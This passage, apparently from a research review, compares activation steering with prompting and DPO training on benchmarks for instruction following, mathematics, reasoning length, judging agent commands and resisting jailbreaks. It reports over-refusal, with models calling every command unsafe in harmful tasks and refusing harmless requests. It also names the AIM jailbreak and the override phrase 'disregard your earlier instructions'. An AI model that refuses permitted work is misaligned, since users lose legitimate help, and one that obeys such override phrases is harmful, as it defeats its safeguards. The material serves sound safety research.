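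The multi-turn test has 600 conversations in which the model runs tools and each result affects what it can do next. The best internal method beat the written instruction on all three models, but both rarely succeeded. The internal method's success rate was 10.5% against 9.5% on Qwen (6 more conversations), 7.0% against 4.7% on Llama (14 more), and 1.2% against 1.0% on Gemma (1 more).

### Mathematics and shorter reasoning

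Cai and colleagues built the mathematics vectors from the difference between GPT-5.1's correct solutions and the model's own. They chose the settings on 60 separate problems, which makes this the most carefully run part of the benchmark. On 280 new problems of the same kind, the best internal method raised accuracy by 2.9 points on Qwen (eight extra problems), 3.2 on Llama (nine) and 0.7 on Gemma (two). The written instruction raised accuracy by 3.6 points on Llama but lowered it on Qwen and Gemma.

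The gains carried over unevenly to two mathematics contests. On Qwen, no internal method raised the number solved of the 40 problems in AMC 2023, but PCA of the paired differences raised it from three to eight of the 30 harder problems in AIME 2024. On Llama, the same method raised the number solved from 10 to 14 on AMC but lowered it from two to one on AIME. With sets this small, a few lucky answers could account for much of the pattern.

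Cai and colleagues built another set of vectors, meant to push the model towards shorter reasoning, from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to the same problems.

| Model | Method | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unsteered | | 80.6% |
| | Written instruction | −41.5% | 77.0% |
| | Difference in means | −3.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | | 50.6% |
| | Written instruction | −29.6% | 47.2% |
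| | Probe weights | −22.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | | 48.4% |
| | Written instruction | −38.4% | 43.8% |
| | Probe weights | −2.3% | 48.4% |

The steering rows show the internal method that shortened the reasoning most. On Llama it lowered accuracy by 17 points, while the written instruction saved more tokens and lowered accuracy by three. On the other two models, steering did not hurt accuracy, but it barely shortened the reasoning.

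### Judging whether an action is safe

In the last domain, the model reads a command that a software agent is about to run, along with the task and the steps so far, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". PCA of the paired differences did better than the written instruction on Qwen (48.3% against 46.9%) and Gemma (51.1% against 48.9%), but the instruction did better on Llama (51.1% against 46.1%).

Steering's leads on Qwen and Gemma mean little, at only four commands out of 288 and three out of 133. Most of the commands were safe, so a program that always printed "safe" would have scored 65% on Qwen's set, 75% on Llama's and 86% on Gemma's. No method was more accurate than this program, which would be useless as a safeguard.

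On tasks with a harmful goal, Qwen and Gemma called every command unsafe under every method, even commands that only listed files or printed a refusal. They were judging the request rather than the command. Steering changed only how often they called commands in harmless tasks unsafe, so the gain from steering looks more like a shift in which answer the models prefer than better judgement.

### Is the comparison fair to steering?

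In the instruction test, the steered model doesn't see the written rule, so the test measures whether a vector can replace an instruction. Many people would instead use a vector to reinforce an instruction. Stolfo and colleagues, and later *Steer Like the LLM*, found gains from this combination that RealControlBench could not have detected.

The benchmark's choice of strengths may also have lowered steering's scores. For the instruction rules, Cai and colleagues tried pushes from 0.5 to 2.5 times the length of the hidden state. On the rules about lowercase text and final questions, the weakest push almost always scored best, so even weaker pushes might have scored higher.

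However, the way they picked the settings favors steering. For most methods, they tried 15 combinations of layer and strength, then reported the best result on the same 200 questions they had used to choose it. The written instruction had no such tuning and still beat steering by more than 50 points on average.

Better methods would narrow that gap. RealControlBench tested only fixed directions. On the format rules of Stolfo and colleagues, with no written rule in the prompt, *Steer Like the LLM* reports that the best trained method for each model reached these scores:

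| Model | Vectors of Stolfo and colleagues | Best trained method | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 30.1% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.1% | 68.7% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.1% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 71.9% | 85.7% |

The best trained method differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the results makes its performance look better than it is. But most of the shortfall in RealControlBench probably comes from using one constant vector. Gemma 2 9B is the exception, because it already follows written rules so well that there is little room for improvement.

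Larger models probably also gain less from steering, because they follow instructions more reliably. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose by almost half from the 2B to the 9B model. But all three models in RealControlBench have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and no test of this kind covers the largest models.

### Steering against safety training

Safety is the area where companies most often use training rather than instructions. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the weights on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. The steering methods were a difference in means, a probe-based method in the style of ITI, and a flow method like FLAS, and they had the same number of examples as DPO. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

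The table shows averages over the three models. The attack is a well-known prompt, called AIM, designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The middle column shows results for the same attack after the researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless examples, without redoing the DPO or recomputing the vectors.

| Method | Harmful requests answered under attack | The same, after harmless fine-tuning | Harmless requests refused |
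|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard added | 41.1% | 73.5% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| Difference in means | 40.7% | 73.9% | 21.7% |
| Probe-based | 40.9% | 73.5% | 20.3% |
| Flow method | 30.8% | 60.2% | 28.1% |

DPO was by far the strongest safeguard, and the two simple steering methods had almost no effect. The flow method gave partial protection, but it made the model refuse as many harmless requests as DPO did and lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 65.9% to 61.6%. Fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of DPO's effect, but the DPO model still complied with fewer harmful requests than the model using the flow method.

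Steering compared better with training when there was little data. With 100 or 200 carefully filtered pairs of examples, mainly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the flow method sometimes matched or beat DPO. DPO kept improving with more examples, while the simple vectors hardly changed. The attacks were fixed prompts, so these results don't cover attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

Guan and colleagues found hidden states more useful for detecting harmful answers than for preventing them. On Qwen2.5-32B, their best probe recognised harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, a separate model that reads the text. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses states the model has already computed, while Qwen3Guard needs roughly 760,000 times as many extra calculations as one of the low-compute probes. They also used a probe to block answers from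 the 14-billion-parameter model after harmless fine-tuning had weakened its DPO. Averaged over two attacks, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. However, they had to run each answer through the 32-billion-parameter model to get the states, so the saving from reusing states did not apply.

### When steering is the better tool

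Steering's clearest advantage is that the user can adjust its strength. A written prompt gives one level of a behaviour, and users who want a little more of it have to reword the prompt by trial and error. Yang and colleagues found that raising the steering strength produced levels of a concept that their written prompt did not reach, but with larger side effects. Jin, Wang and colleagues' experiments on character traits, in which a user could request an approximate score, also support this. Both results rely on trained methods, and neither shows that a carefully graded series of prompts would do worse.

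There is also evidence that steering helps when a user overrides the prompt. A user can write "disregard your earlier instructions", but can't remove a steering vector by typing into the chat. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to suppress a concept in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. The interventions withstood user prompts that defeated a written instruction to avoid the concept. When a model neglects a rule without any attack, the evidence for steering is that adding a vector to the instruction works better than the instruction alone.

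Steering may also work better for personality, emotion and truthfulness. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beat prompting on all three in tests with three models, though prompting stayed ahead on AxBench. This agrees with the trait results for A-PSR. In RealControlBench, by contrast, steering failed completely only on the rules about exact wording or position.

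A shortage of examples is a weaker reason to use steering. Apart from the small safety experiment, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used steering to generate text in languages with little training data. Steering helped most when the prompt contained no examples of the desired text. This suggests that steering vectors and examples supply some of the same information, so a user who has good examples and room for them in the prompt should try prompting first.

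None of these comparisons tests steering when the context window has no room for more instructions. Steering should help there in principle, because a vector takes up no tokens and Zhu and Zhu found that steering for a short span can compete with prompting. But most instructions are a sentence or two long, so saving those tokens matters only when the context is nearly full or the same instruction goes into a very large number of requests. The benchmarks also don't test Turner and colleagues' idea that steering could combine abilities that no prompt brings out together, because they all use behaviours that someone can describe in words.
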